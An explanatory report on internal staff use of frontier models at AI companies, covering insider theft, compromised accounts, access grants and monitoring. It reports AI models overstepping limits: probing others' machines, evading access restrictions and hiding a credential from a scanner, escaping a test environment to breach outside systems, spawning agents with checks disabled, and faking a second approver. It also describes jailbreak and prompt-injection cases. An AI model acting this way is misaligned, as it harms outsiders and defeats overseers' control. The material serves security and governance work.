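# Monitoring how AI company staff use frontier models internally

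## Staff use of frontier models inside AI companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The public uses these models through chat apps, coding tools and a paid interface for programmers (the API). The companies' employees also use them to write code, run experiments, search internal documents and find the causes of faults. They often work with versions that nobody outside the company can access.

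Internal use is the use of a model by the developer's own staff for their work, whether or not the company has released that model. Writers on AI governance more often use the term "internal deployment", which some define more narrowly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. This excludes an engineer's use of a model that customers can also buy. That use still matters to a security team, because the model may have access to source code inside the company that customers never see.

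### How internal use differs from public use

Employees may work with a pre-release model for weeks or months before the public can use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such model, built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited group of employees access, then suspended it after seeing behaviour that earlier tests had missed. The company added safeguards before restoring access to a limited group. Staff with early access are therefore using a model whose behaviour the developer is still discovering. Early access is also valuable to staff. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as with no AI model. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat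 lower.

Some internal versions also have fewer safeguards. Developers train public models to refuse certain requests and add filters that block suspected misuse. Reduced-safeguard models have some of those refusals or filters removed, and researchers call the most permissive kind "helpful-only". Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that researchers often use such versions in evaluations. A tester who wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack learns little from a version that refuses to try. Plenty of internal work doesn't need such a version, and an employee's everyday coding assistant may keep all its refusals.

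Employees also have different access to computing power than customers do. Customers pay for each unit of computing or are limited by a subscription, while employees draw on the developer's own supply and can run several copies of a model at once on a single problem for hours.

The last difference is which systems the model can reach. A connector is a link that lets a model read or change another system, such as a code repository, a calendar or a chat archive. Customers use connectors to reach their own files, while employees use them to reach the AI company's systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's safety policy of November 2026, says that OpenAI staff can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, the workplace chat service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and that this access raises the risk. One internal OpenAI agent lets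 employees request data analyses in ordinary language, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal* lists Slack messages and Google Docs among the agent's sources.

A model with connectors can also make an employee's existing access more useful. Former and current insiders told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, the version of the report published by The Indian Express. Anyone with access to the repository could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Its density and complexity may have put off some would-be thieves, but an AI model can sift through that much material. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict access controls, and that the shared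 one does not contain the model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves.

### One session, step by step

Staff now do much of this work through agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or company systems. A session is one continuous piece of work by a user with a model, including everything an agent does on the user's behalf. A transcript is the stored record of a session, containing the prompts, answers and tool actions.

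Staff can start a session with very little input. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the long computations that produce a model. An engineer asked Claude to work on the problem, gave it some text and access to the computing cluster, and let it choose the method.

An agent that uses company systems needs an identity, because every system checks who is making a request. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes how the company thinks about this. Some agents have their own account, with no human identity attached and only the few permissions needed for one job. Others run on an employee's credentials, and the person at the keyboard is responsible for the result. Clinton sees the problem in cases between these two, where an agent uses a person's delegated identity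 in systems that the person is not watching.

An agent that inherits its user's permissions can open whatever the user can, unless the company has narrowed its access. OpenAI reports that its long-running model, after finding that a computing resource had disappeared, began exploring other live machines in its owner's part of the cluster without good reason. It also tried machines that belonged to other employees but failed, so its access was limited by who owned the machines rather than by what the task required.

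Once the agent has access, it investigates a software fault by reading the repository, the error messages and perhaps the chat channel where colleagues are discussing the failure. Then it runs commands and checks the output. In the Anthropic case, Claude worked through the running jobs and changed one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging option. It reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days. If the fix changes the code, it goes into a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed changes first, and Clinton says that a human reviews the work of the company's main coding agent before anything takes effect.

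The contents of a transcript depend on the logging settings. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can send a company's security team the name of each tool the agent used, the inputs, the outcome and the duration, along with the user's identity and the session. It includes the text of prompts by default. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Clinton notes that the customer has to switch prompt text on. If it is left off, the security team will have a record of what the agent did but not what the employee asked for, which makes it hard to judge the employee.

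A session can also involve more than one agent. Anthropic built an agent to help with security incidents and gave it read-only access to production logs, the use of Slack, and the ability to draft a document. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any human had arrived, the agent found the cause of the fault and asked a second agent over Slack to write the fix. A human reviewed the fix before it went live. The newer model did more with the same permissions, and anyone reconstructing the event would have needed the records of both agents.

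### How much internal use there is

The share of code that models write is the most familiar measure. Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. By July, according to Clinton, one internal agent system accounted for more than half of the code in Anthropic's pull requests.

Counts of agents give a better idea of what a monitoring team faces. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, Soni reported for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. They made more than a billion decisions that month. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes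 most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile at $23,000. In mid-August, the figures were a little over $600 and $7,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). These amounts are based on the prices an outside customer would pay, so they show how much computing the researchers used but are a poor guide to what it cost OpenAI.

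| Company and date | Measure of internal use | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Merged code written by Claude | over 80% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Agents at work at any one time on the main platform | about 30,000 |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | Median researcher's daily use, at API prices | over $600 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Median researcher's daily use, at API prices | $2,400 |
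| OpenAI, October 2026 | 90th-percentile researcher's daily use, at API prices | $23,000 |

Between May and October, the work done by OpenAI's agents rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent-workdays" per researcher per day, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous agent work. The October figure equals about 46 hours of agent activity per researcher per day. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that by mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen. Nobody supervises sixteen agents by reading along as they work, so an employee may honestly not know what the agents did in their name on a given afternoon, and a reviewer who later finds something odd in the record has to allow for that.

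In July, Transformer reported OpenAI's disclosure that the share of its computing power used to write internal code had risen a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so the increase is dramatic partly because the starting point was low. Later figures show that the share continued to rise.

OpenAI and Anthropic measured all of this from their own records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic arrived at its 26% by examining Slack and other internal documents. Anthropic says that lines of code overstate productivity, and OpenAI says that its agents' rising success rates may partly reflect a change in the tasks researchers give them. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company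 releases. The releases have since become more detailed but remain voluntary. None of these figures separates sessions with ordinary models from sessions with pre-release or reduced-safeguard ones, which is a gap for security purposes.

### Watching the user and watching the agent

Two kinds of monitoring use these transcripts. Staff-use monitoring means recording and reviewing what employees ask models to do, in order to find misuse, carelessness and accounts taken over by outsiders. Agent monitoring means reviewing what an agent does to find actions its user did not want or authorise.

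Most of what the companies have published concerns agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. An earlier account, IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), describes a system that reads coding sessions after they end and looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with internal security and compliance rules. The system passes suspicious cases to human reviewers.

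The first half of that test measures the agent against the user's intent. An agent that faithfully helps a thief passes this half, so the theft fails the test only if it breaks the company's rules. The right response to an alarm also depends on who is suspected. The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who may then let the work continue if the alarm was false. That is sensible when the agent is suspected, but a suspected user would be warned and could choose to continue.

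The same kind of record can still expose either problem. In October 2026 US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documentation about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If the allegation is true, the tool did exactly what a disloyal user asked. Questions about who is travelling where are ordinary in an office, so a reviewer would have had little reason to suspect him from the wording alone.

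In the opposite case, OpenAI staff told a long-running model to post its results only to Slack during an internal evaluation. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub. It followed those instructions instead, and got around the restrictions on its access to the outside world to publish its results. In another session, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI says the model stated this purpose openly, both in its comments to the user and in its recorded reasoning. A reviewer who saw only the network traffic could easily have blamed the employee, but the transcript showed who had decided what.

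Clinton calls an agent that drifts from its user's intent "indistinguishable from an insider attack". The affected system cannot distinguish the two, because it receives the same commands from the same account in either case. A reviewer who has the prompts and the agent's reasoning often can, though a careful insider can word a harmful request innocently.

Security engineers make monitoring harder. To find weaknesses in the company's systems before an attacker does, they need the strongest models available, sometimes without the refusals that would stop a public model from attacking anything. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its isolated test environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that in one such exercise, the agents found flaws in almost every service that still had some connection to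 the outside. The engineers who direct this work also need access to the real systems, because a test on a harmless copy can miss important flaws, and they end up with what amounts to a list of ways into the company.

The group is sizeable. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers, who keep its live systems running, onto security infrastructure. Barring everyone with sensitive access from the strongest models would deprive these engineers of the tools they use to defend the company. An alert triggered by every search for a vulnerability would go off all day, and their colleagues would soon learn to ignore it.

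## How staff access can lead to harm

A security team can't treat every search for a weakness as suspicious, so it needs a clearer idea of what it is trying to catch, including who is using the account. An insider is a person with authorised access who causes harm, either deliberately or through carelessness. A deliberate insider might be an engineer who copies files for his own business, or a contractor who lends his access to friends. A careless insider means no harm but takes a risk, such as by giving an agent far more access than its task requires. Executives and system administrators can be insiders too, and some of them can alter the records that would expose them.

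With a compromised account, an outsider is in control. The activity appears under an employee's name, and the employee may know nothing about it.

Staff can cause harm mainly by stealing company secrets, using a model with reduced safeguards to attack outside targets, using someone else's access, or running models carelessly. Theft, stolen logins and carelessness are much older than AI models, so it helps to ask what the model adds to each.

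### Theft by an insider

The best-documented theft by an insider at an AI company happened at Google. Published accounts describe ordinary file copying, with no help from an AI model. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice, his job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware, their software platform and the AI models that ran on it. The original indictment alleged that he copied files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

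The files Linwei Ding took from Google explained how to build and run an AI supercomputer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they included details of Google's custom AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them to train a large model. The first indictment alleged that he took just over 500 files. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the second indictment raised the figure to more than 1,000, and that prosecutors at the trial presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. Within weeks of the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

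Google discovered the uploads by accident, after Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), Google officials learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. They checked surveillance footage and saw that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a US office while Ding was in China. Google then suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network activity history, which showed uploads dating back more than 19 months.

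Google had the evidence in its own records before it suspected the engineer, and it missed at least two chances to catch him earlier. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* says that the copying got past the company's data loss prevention systems, which are supposed to stop confidential files from leaving the network. Google's investigators also noticed one upload before he resigned, but Dark Reading's *Google Engineer Steals AI Trade Secrets for Chinese Companies* says that he explained it away. Google searched properly only after it received a tip about his life outside the office.

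In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out all the espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand. Prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of up to six months. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case is good evidence that an engineer can take a great deal unnoticed, but because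 the espionage counts were thrown out, it is poor evidence about spying for governments.

Ding worked on the systems he copied, so he presumably knew which documents mattered. An agent could give someone from a different team the same advantage. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) quotes Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for the state of Pennsylvania, who points out that coding agents can work out how the parts of a codebase relate, which helps an intruder find the important ones quickly.

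This is why OpenAI's shared code repository worries some of its staff. Reuters reported in November 2026 that some employees were raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI has also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, so a model with the right connectors could search that as well as the code. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

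In reply to the report, OpenAI said it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and has restricted access to sensitive work. Accounts differ on how much a thief could learn from the shared repository. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, people familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that the repository holds the algorithmic secrets that make the company's models faster and more efficient. OpenAI says the repository doesn't contain critical details of the models.

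An agent also changes the evidence a thief leaves behind. The thief has to put a question into words, which gives a reviewer more information than a list of opened files. An engineer on the billing system who asks for a full explanation of a new training method stands out, although she may just be curious. But the explanation may be all a thief needs. Someone who reads a good summary and remembers it doesn't have to move any files, so a tool that monitors files leaving the network won't detect the theft, and the transcript may be the only trace of it.

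Nobody has yet proved in court that an AI company employee stole secrets this way. The charges against the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 involve an internal AI tool, but they remain allegations.

### Turning a reduced-safeguard model on outsiders

An employee could also use the company's model to harm someone outside the company. The most likely person to do this is a researcher or security engineer who already has permission to use a version without the usual refusals.

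Besides helpful-only models, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour, and models trained further on hazardous material to find out how dangerous they could become. Some of these may never go through a full evaluation because nobody plans to release them, so even the company may not know what an employee could do with one. The essay is mainly about outsiders stealing such models, which it warns could lead to more cyberattacks and even new pandemics, but an employee who has permission to use a model doesn't need to steal it.

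No employee of an AI company is publicly known to have used an internal model to break into other organisations' systems, so the concern rests on what the models can do. In July 2026, several OpenAI models left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI says the models were "operating under reduced safeguards" and that the one mainly responsible was a research model it used only internally. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models also reached a customer of Modal Labs and an account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody had asked the models to attack any of these targets, so an employee who wanted a similar result might have had to do little more than ask for it.

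It's less clear how much the missing refusals would help an expert. In the same month, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron used Claude to break into OpenAI. Plumb reports that Claude at first refused to write an attack on a remote system. The researchers found a way around this, and four hours later Claude had broken into their own test copy. They were skilled, and at least one of the models they used was a special version for qualified security practitioners. Refusals probably hinder amateurs more than experts, and most AI company staff are not amateurs.

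This kind of access can also be sold. The security firm ThreatDown says criminals can buy illicit use of accounts like Hacktron's for as little as $800. An employee who can use an unreleased, unrestricted model could sell access that is rarer than this.

A transcript of such an attack would normally contain the target and the commands, which is strong evidence if anyone reads it. But an authorised test can contain very similar commands, so a reviewer would need to know which systems the engineer had permission to attack. An ordinary model often refuses harmful requests, and a reviewer can search for those refusals, but the reduced-safeguard model removes this clue.

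### Compromised accounts and borrowed access

Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI shows how much an attacker can reach through one employee's account. The researchers started with OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on another company's software, Discourse. A flaw in Discourse let them into the forum, and a separate fault in OpenAI's sign-in system let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in there. Some of those people worked for OpenAI, and one had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code. Through Codex, the researchers reached the shared repository. The break-in took less than 72 hours.

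They then asked the agent to propose a harmless change to a documentation file, to prove they had been there, and stopped. Nobody accepted the change. The researchers say they didn't read the source code, although they could have. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes. Hacktron believes it could have gone on to read Slack messages and emails, but did not test this.

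The employee's connected agent made the account so valuable. Without it, the researchers would have had only a chat history and would have needed another way into the code. The incident also shows why permission to read matters separately from permission to change. GitHub can require a second person to approve a change before it takes effect, which protects the code from tampering but doesn't stop an intruder from reading it. According to Plumb, GitHub's permissions cover a whole repository, so a company that keeps everything in one repository can't use them to hide one project from people working on another.

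OpenAI appears to have learned of the problem from Hacktron's own report. It fixed its part about 14 hours later and revoked the affected logins. According to a New York Times report republished by DT Next, OpenAI's security chief called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone so far to prove their point. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

The researchers' requests would have appeared under the employee's name in the usage records. A reviewer might have noticed an unfamiliar device or an odd hour, but could not have told from the text alone who typed the requests. Hacktron also named a security company in the proposed change, which an intruder who wanted to stay hidden would have avoided.

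Prompts were even less useful for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to a small group of partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it, in April 2026. The group reportedly used the access of someone who worked for an outside contractor and informed guesses about where Anthropic kept the model. It did not break into Anthropic's own infrastructure.

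Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the users asked Mythos only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. A check for dangerous requests would have found none, so Anthropic would have needed to notice that the users were unauthorized. No serious damage came to light, but the group defeated the purpose of a restricted release within a day.

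In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral showed that an intruder can reach sensitive material without using the staff's AI tools. Its researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's software directly and failed. Cathedral's AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data and Slack messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Some of the messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report.

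Anthropic says the intruders did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations. It also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and hiding part of what it did, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. In November, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's defences.

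The agents in this case belonged to the attacker, so even a perfect record of what Anthropic's employees asked Claude would probably have contained nothing about the attack. The alarm must have come from some other kind of monitoring.

### Carelessness

Honest employees also cause harm, sometimes in ways that have little to do with agents. In March 2026, a wrong setting in Anthropic's publishing system revealed information about Mythos before the company meant to announce it. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code.

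An agent can make a similar slip more serious because it keeps acting after the mistake. An engineer in a hurry might give an agent his own broad permissions rather than a narrow set, or switch off a confirmation step and forget to restore it. He might also run it in a test environment that is less isolated than he thinks. Three people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees often modified the company's isolated environments for their work, and that the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

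The Hugging Face attack also belongs here, since OpenAI had meant to keep the models contained. The containment was weaker than the company believed, and OpenAI has since concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. Months before the attack, two employees emailed senior executives to say that the newest models were not being monitored adequately during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to keep releases on schedule, according to the New York Times. A monitoring tool then raised an alert on 27 June, weeks before the breach, and Axios reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. A company spokesman told the Times that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously but needs to move faster.

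Many people contributed to these failures, and none of the accounts attributes them to a single employee who ran an agent with the wrong settings. Failures of that kind are probably common, but the public evidence for them is indirect.

Carelessness should be the easiest route to harm to spot in usage records, because a careless person has no reason to hide anything. But the mistake is in the settings, so it will only be visible if the records show which model version ran, what it could reach and which protections were on, as well as the prompts.

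### How the routes compare

No company publishes how often any of this happens, so the rankings below are rough judgements from a handful of cases.

| Route | Public cases at AI companies | Likelihood | Possible damage | Visibility in usage records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by an insider | Google conviction, with no AI model involved | Low, but cases can stay hidden for years | High | Partial: odd searches may stand out, motives rarely do |
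| Reduced-safeguard model used on outsiders | None known | Probably lowest | Potentially the highest | Good, but easy to confuse with authorised testing |
| Compromised or borrowed access | Hacktron, Mythos and Cathedral in 2026; the OpenAI intrusion of 2023 | Moderate to high | Depends on what the account can reach | Poor from prompts, better from signs of who is asking |
| Carelessness | Anthropic's accidental exposures; the failed containment at OpenAI | Highest | Usually small, occasionally severe | Good, if the record includes settings |

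Carelessness is the most likely source of harm because every employee can be careless many times a day, and agents multiply those chances. Break-ins are the next most likely. Hacktron and Cathedral both reported what they had found and then publicised it, but a foreign intelligence service would do neither, so the number of known break-ins is a poor guide to the number of hostile ones. Known thefts are a poor guide for a similar reason, since Ding might have gone unnoticed for longer if he had stayed away from the conference in Beijing.

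*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies' protection is roughly equal to level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A level 3 system can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders but not the best-resourced states. The essay came out before the Hacktron and Cathedral break-ins. A small team using commercially available AI models carried out at least the first. This makes the estimate seem too high for the systems the intruders reached, although neither team claimed to have obtained model weights.

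The potential damage is hardest to compare. A company whose employee steals from it loses an advantage over its rivals, but it can at least decide how much to spend on preventing theft. Misuse of a model with reduced safeguards would harm outsiders who had no say in who got access to it. This gives companies a reason to monitor sessions with these models closely, even though no employee is known to have misused one. There are also far fewer of these sessions to monitor than ordinary coding sessions.

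Prompts can show what a thief is curious about or what an attacker is targeting, but reading them would have helped little against the Mythos group and probably not at all against Cathedral. A company that reads every prompt but doesn't check who is logged in, from where and with what permissions would miss much of what went wrong in 2026.

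## Deciding who may use which model

A company can prevent some misuse by limiting access, instead of detecting it afterwards. If an employee can't open a project's files, she can't ask an agent to summarise them, and nobody has to work out later whether she was curious or planned to sell the summary. Removing a permission also removes a kind of misuse that the company would otherwise have to monitor for, so decisions about access come first.

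Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise from February 2026 in which monitoring would have been little help. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. The prompt looked mostly like routine setup instructions but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes would not have flagged them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of reach.

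Access rules have limits too, because they can't stop people who need access from misusing it. An engineer who repairs the login system, for example, could also sabotage it. Very strict rules can also backfire. Clinton warns that when security teams simply refuse, employees turn to unapproved tools, which give the teams no records and which they usually can't switch off.

### The terms of a grant

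A grant permits a particular person to use a particular model on set terms. Whoever writes it has to choose the model version, which safeguards to switch off, which connectors and data to allow, how long the grant lasts and who approves it.

The model version largely determines how much an employee can do, and how much an intruder could do with the employee's account. Staff with the best model work faster and may find its faults before customers do, which favours wide access. But the company understands its newest model least. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests.

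OpenAI bases its rule on what a model can do. It says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it requires its strictest security measures for work involving its specialised cyber models or Astra, which it thought might have reached its highest category of cyber risk. Clinton's team gives agents to a small group first and expands access after reviewing the records.

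A grant should also name the model version it covers, because a key that opens every model on a platform gives access to stronger models as the company adds them. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

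Safeguards can be chosen separately from the model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters and Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. A strict grant switches off only the filters that interfere with the task. For example, someone testing defences against hacking needs the cyber filters off, but not the filters on pathogens. Switching off every filter at once is more convenient for a researcher who keeps running into refusals, but it removes safeguards unrelated to the work.

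People can get access to a model without its usual safeguards even when nobody has deliberately decided they should. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later used a model to review the stored conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company did not notice the problem for eleven months, but somebody could have noticed much sooner if the filters and their logs had had separate switches.

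Connectors make agents useful, since an agent that can't read error logs will struggle to explain an error. They also let information leak between systems that used to be separate, which Clinton considers the most likely danger from agents at many organisations. In Claude Cowork, an administrator first enables a connector, and each employee then authorises their own account. The administrator can also remove individual actions, so that an agent can draft an email but not send it, or search a database but not delete anything. Removing actions is often a better compromise than blocking the whole connector.

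Data can leak even through an approved connection. An outsider showed Anthropic that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude Cowork upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic's own service was on the list of permitted destinations because Cowork can't work without it. The company fixed the flaw, and now treats permitting an address as permitting everything that can be done through it.

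A connector determines which system a model can reach, but the company still has to decide which data the model can read there. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and can lead to breakthroughs, according to a Reuters report republished by NDTV. A researcher might solve a problem by reading about another team's failed experiment. Restricting her to the data her own project needs may slow her down, but it limits what she, or a thief using her account, could take.

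Permanent access, which security teams call standing access, suits an engineer who may have to repair a service at any hour. But permissions often remain after people change teams or projects end, and anyone who takes over the account can use them. Some companies ask staff to prove their identity again at short intervals, as Anthropic does every hour for its most powerful cloud accounts. This helps against stolen sessions, but an employee who no longer needs the access can log in again, so the access also needs an end date.

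The last choice is who approves access. A manager knows the work and can answer quickly, but also wants the work finished. A security specialist from outside the team is slower but more independent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that access to models with a "High" level of dangerous capability may require additional approvals. Clinton argues that only people with the authority to accept a risk should accept it, which is a good reason to record the approver's name and not just their team.

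Nobody would get much done if every employee had to go through all of this to use a coding assistant. A company can bundle the choices into access tiers:

- Everyday access comes with the job. It covers released models with their safeguards on and the connectors that the employee's role requires.
- Early access covers pre-release models. The company opens it to a limited group, with fewer connectors, and reviews the group regularly.
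- Exceptional access covers reduced-safeguard models. Each person applies separately and gives a purpose and an end date.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published parts of such a scheme, though apparently not a complete one.

### When an agent inherits its user's permissions

An agent that can open whatever its user can may expose files the user would never have found. Companies often give people more access than they need, which causes few problems partly because people use so little of it. An engineer might have access to thousands of old documents without ever coming across the salary spreadsheet that somebody once shared with the whole company by mistake. An agent searching every available file for information about budgets could find the spreadsheet in seconds and quote it in an answer. Since the engineer was allowed to open the file, no system would record a break-in.

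An employee's access can also pass to agents the employee doesn't know about. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm it because the company's monitoring didn't cover the session. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

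One remedy is to give the agent a separate identity with its own short list of permissions. This works well for a narrow, repeated job such as sorting support tickets. It also makes the records clearer, because the agent's actions no longer appear under a person's name. But if the agent can read files that some of its users can't, those users may be able to get the contents by asking it, so the company has to check the person making each request as well as the agent. Anthropic has not settled whether agents in general should have their own identity or act as extensions of their users, and suspects the answer is a mixture.

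A company can also keep the agent tied to the user but limit its permissions to the task. Claude Cowork receives a token, a digital pass that lasts for one session and grants less access than the user's own login. The company can cancel the token without locking the employee out. In Cowork's remote sessions, the passwords for connected systems stay outside the environment where the agent works, so an agent that is tricked cannot reveal them. It is difficult to predict which permissions a task will need. Fixing a bug may lead to a part of the system that nobody anticipated, and an engineer who repeatedly has to stop and request more permissions will ask for all of them next time.

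Narrow permissions are also less effective when agents can ask each other for help, as Anthropic's incident-response agent did when it asked a second agent for a code fix. Clinton says the worst possible outcome was a proposed change containing a line from the production logs, since a human still had to review it. With a less careful second agent, the first might have been able to get much more done than its own permissions allowed.

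Approval by a second person is the slowest remedy and works best for rare, serious actions. Claude Code originally asked users to confirm each risky step, and Anthropic found that they approved about 93% of the requests. People paid less attention the more requests they saw. Anthropic then put the agent in a restricted environment where it could work freely, which cut the number of requests by 84%. A colleague who has to approve dozens of actions a day would probably become just as careless, so companies should save second-person approval for actions such as accessing model weights, changing live systems and granting access to reduced-safeguard models.

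The company must also check that the second person is not the first person using another account. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, then used another account it controlled to make the change look approved. Two accounts are therefore weak evidence of two people, unless the company has tied each account to an employee and that employee's device. Even then, the two employees could be working together, or one could approve carelessly as a favour to the other.

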